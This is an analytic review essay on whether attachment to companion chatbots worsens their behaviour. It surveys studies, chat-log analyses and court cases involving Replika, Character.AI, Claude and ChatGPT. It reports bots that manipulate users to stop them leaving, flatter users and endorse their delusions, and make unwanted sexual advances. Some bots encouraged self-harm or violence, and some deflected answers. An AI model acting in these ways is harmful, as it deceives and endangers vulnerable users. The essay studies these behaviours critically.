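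Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the warmth instructions from the earlier study, without retraining it, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. The same instructions raised Llama's score on school mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved its score on medical reasoning. They suggest that the long prompt may have helped Llama reason through the mathematics. The effect of asking for warmth depends on the model and the task.

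### Warm models that stay accurate

A chatbot can be trained to be warm without losing much factual accuracy. Shi and colleagues built a second training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, most of them taken from the training portions of the same datasets. When the three models were trained on warm answers to these examples, their scores on trivia, misconceptions and medicine changed by no more than 3 points in either direction. But the models had in effect been trained for these tests, and a companion app's developer can't match training data as closely to whatever users will ask.

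The warm models still did badly on one test, which checked whether a model under pressure contradicts what it has said it believes. Their honesty scores fell by 9 to 23 points. The researchers also trained versions that were warm in emotional conversations but firm with users who wanted agreement and direct about facts. The honesty scores of two of these fell by only 6 and 8 points, and the third rose by 20. There was no neutral control this time, so warmth may not explain the whole drop, but varying the tone seems safer than being warm about everything. A varied tone may be harder to sell in a companion app, where customers expect a loving character to stay loving when the customer is wrong.

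Cheung and Yang's *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly found that generic warmth training weakened some small models' refusals of harmful requests, but that training on conversations in which a warm assistant calmed difficult users preserved both warmth and safety.

Shi and colleagues then varied the user's emotional state by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the test questions. They tested the original, warm and variable-tone versions of Llama and DeepSeek. Honesty improved in all six, by 5 to 24 points, and sycophancy fell slightly. Trivia scores fell by 4 points in the original Llama and 5 in the warm one, so warmth did not make emotional users much worse off. The original Llama's medical reasoning score dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes suggested a crisis service instead of answering.

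These results differ from the finding that sadness made warm models especially unreliable. The studies used different models, wording and training data, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. In both studies, the emotions appeared in short remarks that researchers had written, and Shi and colleagues did not test affection for the bot.

### Bots that resist a goodbye

Warm bots can also make it hard for users to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first tested how bots in six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the bot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

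| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. In about a third of the manipulative replies, the bot complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it hinted that the user would miss something, said it would be hurt, or described physically holding the user back.

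Each test used a new profile or a fresh conversation, so the bots' clingy behaviour does not require an attached user. The study did not test whether this behaviour is stronger with someone who has talked to the bots for months.

The audit also could not establish why the bots did it. A company might have trained or instructed them to keep people talking, or a bot might have been playing a clingy character. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. Chai had published its methods for training bots to be engaging, yet of the five apps that produced manipulative replies, it produced them at the lowest rate. A business that profits from engagement may encourage such replies, but this audit is weak evidence of how it does so.

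The researchers then measured the effect on users by having 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and choose a goodbye message. The bot answered with one of six scripted replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from an imaginary company's bot and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
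|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but people who got a neutral goodbye left almost at once, so the increase amounted to about three more messages and 80 more seconds. People stayed out of curiosity, annoyance or politeness, not because the replies made the conversation more enjoyable. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

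The researchers did not ask directly about trust, but readers rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. The most forceful tactics also made readers more inclined to leave the app and warn other people. The most effective tactic, hinting at one more thing to say, did not make them more inclined to do either, so a company that watched for complaints and cancellations might never notice it. If the company also trained the bot on whether users kept chatting, the bot would probably learn that tactic before the others.

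In another experiment, with 1,160 people, this tactic worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. But ten more minutes does little to deepen a relationship, and De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt might work better on people with a stronger bond.

### A month with a bot

Longer trials have measured users' attachment, but not whether the bot began to give worse replies. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The main outcomes were the users' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

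The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported differences between voice and text, but the revised abstract does not. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes under every condition. That doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or dependent people may use a chatbot more. People who trusted the bot and felt drawn to it were also more dependent on it, but it's unclear which came first.

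Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the bot's personality more precisely. They made five versions of the bot, from cold and formal to intensely relationship-seeking, by shifting the activations of Llama 3.1 70B by different amounts, much as Lu and colleagues did along the Assistant Axis. The friendlier versions expressed emotions, claimed life experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

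The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with one version of the bot every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned the topics (emotional or political) and whether the bot could remember earlier chats. Because they set the bot's behaviour in advance, the trial measured how the bot affected users but could not show whether users' attachment changed the bot.

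Relationship-seeking bots made people more attached. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who talked to these bots reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people who talked to cold ones, and felt about 10 points more understood. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Memory had little effect on attachment. At the end of the month, 44% of all participants chose to say goodbye to their bot. The odds of doing so were about twice those in a separate group after a single conversation.

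Users' attachment and enjoyment both peaked when the bot's friendliness was set to half the maximum, and fell at higher settings, where the bot was pushier. The typical model released in 2025 scored a little over a quarter of the maximum, so if companies make their models somewhat friendlier, attachment may rise before users start to object.

The friendly versions' appeal also faded. Users rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Meanwhile, users grew sadder at parting from the bot. About 23% of participants came to want the bot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that making a bot friendly leads to one more such person for every 23 users, or one for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

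In *PRISM-X*, people gave high ratings to relationship-seeking replies in short conversations with unfamiliar bots. A company that trained a bot on such ratings would overestimate how much users would enjoy its friendliness after a month, and would release a bot that left them more attached. The trial supports one half of a possible cycle, that a bot's warmth makes people attached. It does not test the other half, that attached people's messages or ratings make the bot worse.

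### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Warmth that relieves loneliness might be worth having even if it causes some errors. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and other colleagues found short-term benefits. Participants in one of its studies talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and felt less lonely after every session. They were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. But loneliness fell in the control group too, so some of the improvement would have happened without the bot.

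*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which people were randomly assigned to spend at least ten minutes a day either with a companion chatbot or playing word games. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot users did want more contact with other people after one and two weeks, which is a little reassuring for anyone who worries that a bot will replace their friends.

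In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking bot improved users' mood after each conversation by a few points, but the benefit shrank over time. At the end, their emotional health was the same as that of people who had used a cold bot, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a very small difference. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics. Everyone in these comparisons used a chatbot, so the results don't show whether using one is better than using none.

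Longer-term evidence is less favourable. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier. Following people over time helps to establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but something else in their lives could have affected both.

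Companion chatbots can probably make people feel better for an evening, but there is little evidence so far that they cure loneliness. We can't judge a bot's behavior by these benefits, because it could comfort someone every night and still agree that he should stop taking his medication.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would give the same model the same requests from attached and unattached users and keep everything else the same. Earlier experiments mixed attachment with distress, isolation or overdependence.

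A researcher could start with a long scripted conversation on a topic such as a woman's insomnia and her quarrels with her sister. In one version, she tells the bot that she loves it and missed it all day. In the other, she is just as distressed and open, but says these things about a friend. The two versions then contain the same amount of affection and differ only in whom it is for. The bot's earlier replies must also be identical in both, because a bot that has already been romantic may stay romantic whatever the user says.

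Both versions would end with the same requests. The woman might ask whether to stop her medication, cut off her sister or trust a false health claim. Judges would count the harmful replies without knowing which version produced them. Reliably detecting an increase in harmful replies from 10% to 15% would require about 700 independent replies for each version, which a model can write in an afternoon. Repeating the experiment with a summary from the bot's memory in place of the conversation would also test learning through memory.

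The weakness of this design is that the affection is scripted. Real attached users may show it in ways a researcher would not think to write, such as coming back every night or forgiving a bad answer. A trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues could supply real conversations from people who became attached during the month. But the friendly bots that produced more attachment also wrote warmer replies, so comparing their users with the cold bots' users would again mix the effects of attachment and warmth. Comparing attached and unattached users of the same bot would avoid that, but those users would differ in other ways, perhaps including how unhappy they were at the start. Researchers would need both the scripted experiment and the same-bot comparison, and could be fairly confident if the results agreed.

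Neither would test whether attached users change a bot through training. To test that, researchers would have to show attached and unattached people the same replies, collect equal numbers of ratings from each group, and train a separate copy of the same model on each group's ratings. If the copy trained on attached users' ratings then gave everyone more harmful replies than the other copy did, attachment would have made the system worse.

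## What chat logs and surveys show about attached users

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence about real attachment comes from people who became attached outside an experiment. Some of them talked to a chatbot for months or years, far longer than any trial has lasted. But whatever made them attached may also have led to the bot's bad replies. Where researchers found the conversations also matters a great deal. One study covers a week of ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, while another covers 19 people who believed a chatbot had harmed them.

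### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that do not fit their own values. They call this disempowerment and looked for three kinds:

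- Reality distortion, in which the bot could lead someone to believe something false, for example by confirming that government agents are following him.
- Value judgement distortion, in which the user leaves moral questions to the bot, such as whether her husband is a bad person.
- Action distortion, in which the user hands over personal decisions, or sends a love interest messages that the bot wrote.

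Transcripts rarely show what users did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient, which could do harm but usually doesn't. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

Language models did most of the reading to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations that were irrelevant or in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each kind of potential, from none to severe. It also rated four things the researchers expected to increase the risk: attachment, dependence, vulnerability and treating the AI as an authority. The table gives the scale for attachment, with quotations from the paper. The first two examples are invented.

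| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | A practical relationship centred on tasks | Asks for help with a spreadsheet and leaves |
| Mild | A comfortable bond and pleasant routines, with independent self-worth | Enjoys saying good morning to the bot before work |
| Moderate | A strong bond that takes the place of other relationships | "you understand me better than anyone" |
| Severe | A sense of self bound up with the AI | "I don't know who I am without you" |

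Among moderately and severely attached users, the most common pattern was using Claude in place of a therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner. In one severe group, people gave the bot a name and an anniversary date, and over half said the relationship was real and not role-play. They also wrote long instructions and "memory files" to bring the same partner back in a new conversation. Attachment can directly change a bot's behaviour this way, because users write the text that tells the bot in the next conversation to love them.

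Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in personal subjects. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use. (The 8% includes moderate cases and all three kinds, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.076%.)

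In the reality distortion cases, Claude seldom invented falsehoods. More often it agreed too firmly with what the user already suspected, sometimes writing "CONFIRMED". The user then built on the answer and asked again, and most of these conversations became more extreme. Conversations in the other two groups mostly stayed at the same level, with the user coming back for another verdict or script.

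The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted in ways that did not fit their values in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely minimum, since most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never tell it. But false alarms could also inflate rates this low. A rater that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations would produce a rate of about 0.05% even if no user had been affected.

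The main check on the rater was also lenient, because it measured how often the ratings fell within one level of a human's. More than 95% did, but on a four-level scale, a rater that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

### Whether attachment explains the harm

All four risk factors were associated with more disempowerment potential, and the step-by-step increase was clearest for dependence and vulnerability. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, attachment and treating the AI as an authority were most strongly associated with signs of actual harm.

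This is the most direct evidence so far that attachment and harm occur together in ordinary use, but it is only a correlation. Vulnerable people may be more likely both to get attached and to ask risky questions. Suppose that 10% of vulnerable users' conversations go badly, compared with 1% of other users', and that vulnerable users get attached more often. Attached users' conversations would then go badly more often even if attachment had no effect.

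| Conversations that go badly | Attached users | Unattached users |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 30 of 300 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Not vulnerable | 3 of 300 (1%) | 87 of 8,700 (1%) |
| Everyone | 33 of 600 (5.5%) | 157 of 9,400 (1.7%) |

Overall, attached users' conversations go badly more than three times as often as unattached users' do, perhaps only because more attached users are vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues could test this by comparing attached and unattached users who are equally vulnerable, but they report the association for each factor separately.

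Length could have a similar effect. In a conversation of 200 exchanges, the user has more chances to express love, the bot has more chances to say something harmful, and the user has more time to act on it and report back. Opus 4.5 also made all the ratings for each conversation from the same transcript. If it treated a declaration of love as unhealthy, it might have rated the rest of that conversation more harshly.

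Some of the association probably comes from how the ratings are defined. A dependent user brings most problems to the AI, and a user with severe action distortion potential leaves many decisions to it, so we would expect the two ratings to rise together.

Another weakness of the result for actual harm is that the researchers could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who thinks of the bot as her partner is more likely to come back and say that the message she sent her sister on its advice was a disaster. An unattached user might have the same experience and never mention it. This could make attachment look more dangerous than it is, even if the bot gave both users the same advice.

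The study also looks at people and chatbots together, so it is hard to tell how susceptible the chatbot itself is. The ratings for reality distortion depend mostly on what Claude said, but the other two depend heavily on how much the user delegated to it. The analysis of attachment and potential combines all three ratings, so Claude may have given attached users worse replies, or attached users may have relied more heavily on ordinary ones.

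### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users showed signs, often including expressions of regret, of having acted against their own values or judgement.

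People therefore seem to approve of this kind of help until they notice that it has gone wrong, and someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may never notice. Simulated users did the same in the experiments on feedback gaming, and this makes OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o easier to understand. However, the ratings in this comparison come only from people who chose to give them, and they apply to whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The comparison also doesn't separate attached users from others, so we can't tell from it whether attachment makes people rate harmful replies more highly.

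The researchers tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would reduce disempowering ones. They sampled 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, then used the reward model to pick the best reply to each prompt. These replies were about as disempowering as those picked without it, so the reward model neither favoured such replies, as users apparently did, nor discouraged them.

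Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise continued over several months, however, and more of the users also seemed vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, people had become more open with them, or different people were giving the ratings.

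### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI's study of its own users is larger but less detailed about harm. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search over 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. The project also included the four-week trial that Fang and colleagues reported. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues.

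This supports one part of the case that attached users could influence a bot's training. If a company trained on a random sample of conversations, a few people would supply much of the emotional material. Han and colleagues found something similar at Meta, where heart reactions were concentrated in conversations that included bonding with the AI. But Phang and colleagues counted cues in conversations, not ratings, and an emotional conversation does not prove attachment, since someone might cry to ChatGPT about a divorce one evening without becoming attached to it.

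The study focused on ChatGPT's voice mode, whose users may differ from people who type. People also chose whether to answer the survey, and those who care a lot about ChatGPT had more reason to do so.

### Unwanted advances from Replika

Companion apps have far more attached users than general assistants, which most people use for work or information. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 reviews of Replika posted on Google's app store from September 2017 to October 2023. After removing very short and very long reviews, they kept 35,105 negative ones, used GPT-3.5 to look for complaints of sexual harassment, and checked the results by hand. This left 800 reviews.

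In 177 of these reviews, users said the bot kept making advances after they had objected. In 106, it sent or asked for unwanted photos. Another 93 described flirting that led to an offer of a paid subscription, and 85 described failed safety measures. Some of these users had set the bot to be a friend or a brother, told it to stop, or repeatedly given its replies a thumbs-down, without any effect that they could see.

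Seventy-nine reviewers complained that the behaviour began very early. One said it took five minutes. Another reported that by the seventh message the bot said it had missed them and offered blurred lingerie pictures. Seven messages are too few to form a deep attachment, but the bot acted as if the relationship already existed, as in the tests of goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues.

Other users may have helped make Replika behave this way. Its chief executive said that by August 2021 it was running on a version of the language model GPT-2 that the company had fine-tuned on user feedback. If people who enjoyed flirting gave most of the positive ratings, the bot could have learned to flirt with everyone. One reviewer guessed that other users were responsible, complaining that people had turned it into a pervert.

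But the company was changing Replika at the same time. Complaints rose when it let avatars send selfies in September 2022 and peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, apparently that December. They fell after the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. Some of the advances look more like a sales technique than something the bot picked up from its users, but researchers can't distinguish the two from the reviews.

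The sample consists entirely of complaints, and 317 of the 800 were too vague to classify. Attached users are probably underrepresented, since people who love an app don't usually give it a bad review. Only 20 reviewers wrote that their earlier experiences with Replika had been more meaningful. The study is good evidence that a companion bot can behave badly towards people who don't want a romance with it, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

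### Conversations that companion users shared

People who like their companion bots often post screenshots of their chats on Reddit. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts from 10,149 members of the main Replika forum. Two people read 2,000 of them and developed a list of harmful behaviours, which GPT-4o then applied to the rest. The study found harmful behaviour in about 29% of the full collection.

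| Kind of harmful behaviour | Share of harmful cases |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence, including role-play | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression, such as control or infidelity | 25.9% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Encouraging drug use or self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations, including pretended ones | 4.1% |

Relational transgression has no real equivalent in an ordinary assistant. Replika told one user to leave work early to spend more time with it, and told another that it had slept with somebody else and thought it was worth it. A person in love with the bot might be devastated by a reply that a stranger would find funny. In cases like these, attachment makes a reply more harmful without making the bot more likely to give it.

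Zhang and colleagues also sorted the cases by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the bot took part. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) summarises the bot's four possible roles: a perpetrator does the harm itself, an instigator encourages the user to do it, a facilitator provides the means, and an enabler supports something harmful that the user began. Enabling is close to the yea-sayer effect, and it is the role in which an attached user's own ideas would most influence the bot.

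The 29% is not a reliable estimate of how often Replika's replies are harmful. Users post chats that are strange, touching or shocking, and one popular challenge on the forum was to hand the bot an imaginary gun and see what it did. The definition of harm is also broad enough to include calling the French Open a golf tournament. GPT-4o may have labelled too many cases harmful, since the two human readers found harm in only 23% of the 2,000 they read.

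*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 30,000 screenshots from forums about several companion apps, including Character.AI, Chai and Replika. Software scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions. When a user's message scored 0.1 higher for joy, the bot's reply scored about 0.03 higher on average. The link was almost as strong for love, but only about a third as strong for anger. The bots were less angry and more cheerful than their users overall.

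An affectionate user therefore tends to get affection back, which is one way a relationship could deepen. Some of the similarity probably comes from both sides playing out the same scene. In a pretend wedding, for example, the user and the bot will both sound happy. Matching someone's mood is not harmful in itself, and responding to grief with jokes would be worse.

About 27% of the conversations contained strongly sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm content. The bot played along with roughly 60% to 70% of users' sexual or violent messages and about 45% of their harassing ones. It seldom refused. In one example, a user wrote that they would try to end their life that night, and the bot replied "Goodbye". The figures for playing along are rough, because GPT-4.1 sorted the replies and agreed with human readers only 61% of the time.

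Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their counts are less one-sided. In the opening turn, 662 users and 623 bots wrote something strongly violent. The gap was wider for sexual content, at 674 users and 383 bots. A typical screenshot also contains only five turns from what may be a much longer conversation, so its first message is often not the conversation's first. Whoever took the screenshot chose where to start it, and might well have left out an earlier message in which they provoked the bot or the bot provoked them.

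The sample is even less typical because Reddit users most often responded to harmful posts with jokes and mock praise, which rewards people for posting the worst chatbot replies they can get. The companion app forums also share many members with mental health forums, so their users may be unhappier than the average companion app user.

### Logs from people with delusions

Complete chat logs show what cropped screenshots leave out, but few people will give researchers years of private conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses complete logs from 19 people, totaling 391,562 messages. Many of the participants came from a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them, and journalists referred others. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They excluded logs that showed no sign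 of delusions.

More than 70% of the bots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the bot told the user that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as having feelings or consciousness. All 19 users expressed friendship or love for the bot, and at some point treated it as sentient.

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the bot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This is the clearest sign in these logs that expressions of attachment affect what a bot writes next, though the bot may only be imitating the conversation so far, as it usually does. Romance and delusion did not always increase together, since users endorsed delusions less than half as often as usual after a romantic message.

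Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot as after other messages. Moore and colleagues allow that the chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, and that people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to start a romance.

The bots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and the bots discouraged self-harm or suggested help after 56% of them but encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the bots discouraged violence after only 17% of them. The paper gives two figures for how often the bots encouraged violence, 33% in its charts and 17% in one passage. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a bot.

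Everyone in the study had both delusions and a bond with the chatbot, so the study has no comparison group. Millions of people may be just as fond of a chatbot and have no delusions. The software that labelled the messages also made many mistakes. In a random sample of 280 labels, it marked a behaviour as present 49 times, but most human readers agreed with only 19 of these. They also found six cases it had missed. The percentages are therefore probably too high for many behaviours, though the researchers checked every message about suicide or violence by hand.

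### Who leads whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same collection to ask whether users or bots drive the delusions. In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect then fades. They estimated separately how strongly the user influences the bot, the bot influences the user, and each influences its own later messages.

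Influence is measured in log-odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for one message's influence to fall by half.

| Influence | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Average build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on bot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Bot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
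| Bot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the bot, but only about 1% of that effect remains after three turns, compared with about 44% of the effect of the bot's own messages. The bots endorsed delusions often, in 29% of their messages, so the effects of those messages accumulated. On average, the bot's own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again.

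This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a bot's persona depends heavily on the latest message. The bot's own words may also keep it from recovering. If so, an attached user who keeps one conversation open for months would be more exposed than someone who starts a new one each day. But the bot's messages may also resemble each other because the conversation stays on one subject, or because stored memories keep bringing the delusion back. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such causes. A model that let bots influence users fitted the data much better than one that didn't, which is evidence of a two-way process but not proof.

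They tracked delusions but did not measure affection. The same method could test whether growing affection comes before harmful replies, using logs from companion users who report harm and from those who don't.

### Where the studies agree and clash

In most of these studies, the bots usually went along with users. Claude confirmed users' suspicions, companion bots joined in violent scenes, and ChatGPT told people their theories were historic. In the Claude data, personal and emotional conversations were riskier than technical ones, and most of the worst cases in the other studies also came from such conversations.

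The rates range from one in 1,300 Claude conversations to more than a quarter of the Reddit screenshots, mostly because the researchers counted different things and looked in different places. Sharma and colleagues took a random sample and reported one severe kind of distortion, while people on Reddit had picked out their most remarkable conversations. The products also differ, and Claude in December 2025 was a much more capable model than anything Replika was using in 2022.

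The evidence differs more substantially on whether the bot or the user takes the lead. Replika's reviewers describe a bot that pursued people who had told it to stop. In the Claude data, users usually sought the validation they received. Both findings are plausible, because reviewers complain about what they did not want, and users who get the answer they hoped for have no reason to complain. If attachment makes a bot worse, the effect is more likely to appear when users seek validation, because their wishes shape the reply.

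Surveys of users' wellbeing also conflict. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to one-sided attachment, reviews some studies that link companion use to greater loneliness on average and others that find companion use relieves loneliness about as well as human contact. According to Chu and colleagues, 3% of Replika users in one survey credited the bot with easing suicidal thoughts. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, found that sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with other people.

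However, loneliness may come first, as it seemed to for some people in the 12-month study that Hedrih describes. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports that the link with lower wellbeing is stronger among people who confide in and rely on the bot more. A survey that covers only the user can't show whether the bot gave these people worse advice than it gave others.

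## Deaths, lawsuits and withdrawn companions

Court cases can provide some evidence that user surveys lack, because a court may see the whole conversation and can hear from people who knew the user and from the company that made the chatbot. The best-known cases are those of Jaswant Singh Chail, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Only Chail's has ended with a judge's findings, and that was a criminal case in which the company was not on trial.

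### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Chail, who was 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. For three weeks he had been talking to a Replika companion called Sarai, which he believed was an angel he would join after death. *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (Lee, BBC, 2023) described Sarai as an AI "girlfriend" that had encouraged his plans.

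According to the *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which troops under British command killed hundreds of Indians. He applied for police and army jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on November 9 and joined Replika on December 2, so the bot did not give him the idea or prompt him to buy the weapon.

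Sarai both encouraged and discouraged him. On December 5 he told it he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. According to extracts prosecutors read in court, it said that it was impressed and that it absolutely did. Six days later he said he would probably die achieving his purpose, and it answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On December 22 he asked about going after his target early, and it told him this would be all right. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

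Chail told the police that he gave up at the castle because he remembered Sarai saying his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this. The bot may therefore have contributed both to his going there and to his giving up.

Three psychiatrists gave evidence and disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic. Two of them, on opposite sides of that question, thought the chatbot might have strengthened his resolve. Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by December 25 but had first thought of killing the Queen while he was well. He sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital, and made no finding on whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Replika.

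The chat logs are consistent with a bot learning from the current conversation. Chail introduced the ideas of the assassin, the love affair and the afterlife, and Sarai mostly played along. It accepted him as an assassin on his fourth day with the app, so it agreed to something alarming without months of affection first. Replika's maker had also trained the bot on users' feedback, which could have made it more agreeable with everyone, but the court had no reason to examine that.

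### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to bots on Character.AI, especially one that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

In messages published by the *New York Times*, the character told Sewell not to talk about suicide and said it would die if it lost him. In their last exchange, he said he could come home to it, and it urged him to. Garcia also alleged that the bots had sexual conversations with her son. Character.AI replied that Sewell had rewritten some of the bot's messages, including the most explicit ones. The app let users edit the bot's messages, and any rewritten message would have become part of the text the bot was imitating.

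Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that companies had given chatbots "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The last exchange suggests the opposite problem, that the chatbot had too little memory. An invitation to come home is harmless in a love story, and alarming only to someone who remembers that the boy has talked about killing himself. A chatbot that had connected the two might have detected the danger. The published messages don't show how much of the earlier conversation this one could still read.

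In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to go ahead. She declined, for the time being, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, as Payne reported in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025). She dismissed only the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google said it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not created, designed or managed its app.

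At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether it would justify a claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. In January 2026, before a jury could hear the evidence in Garcia's case, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms.

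### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

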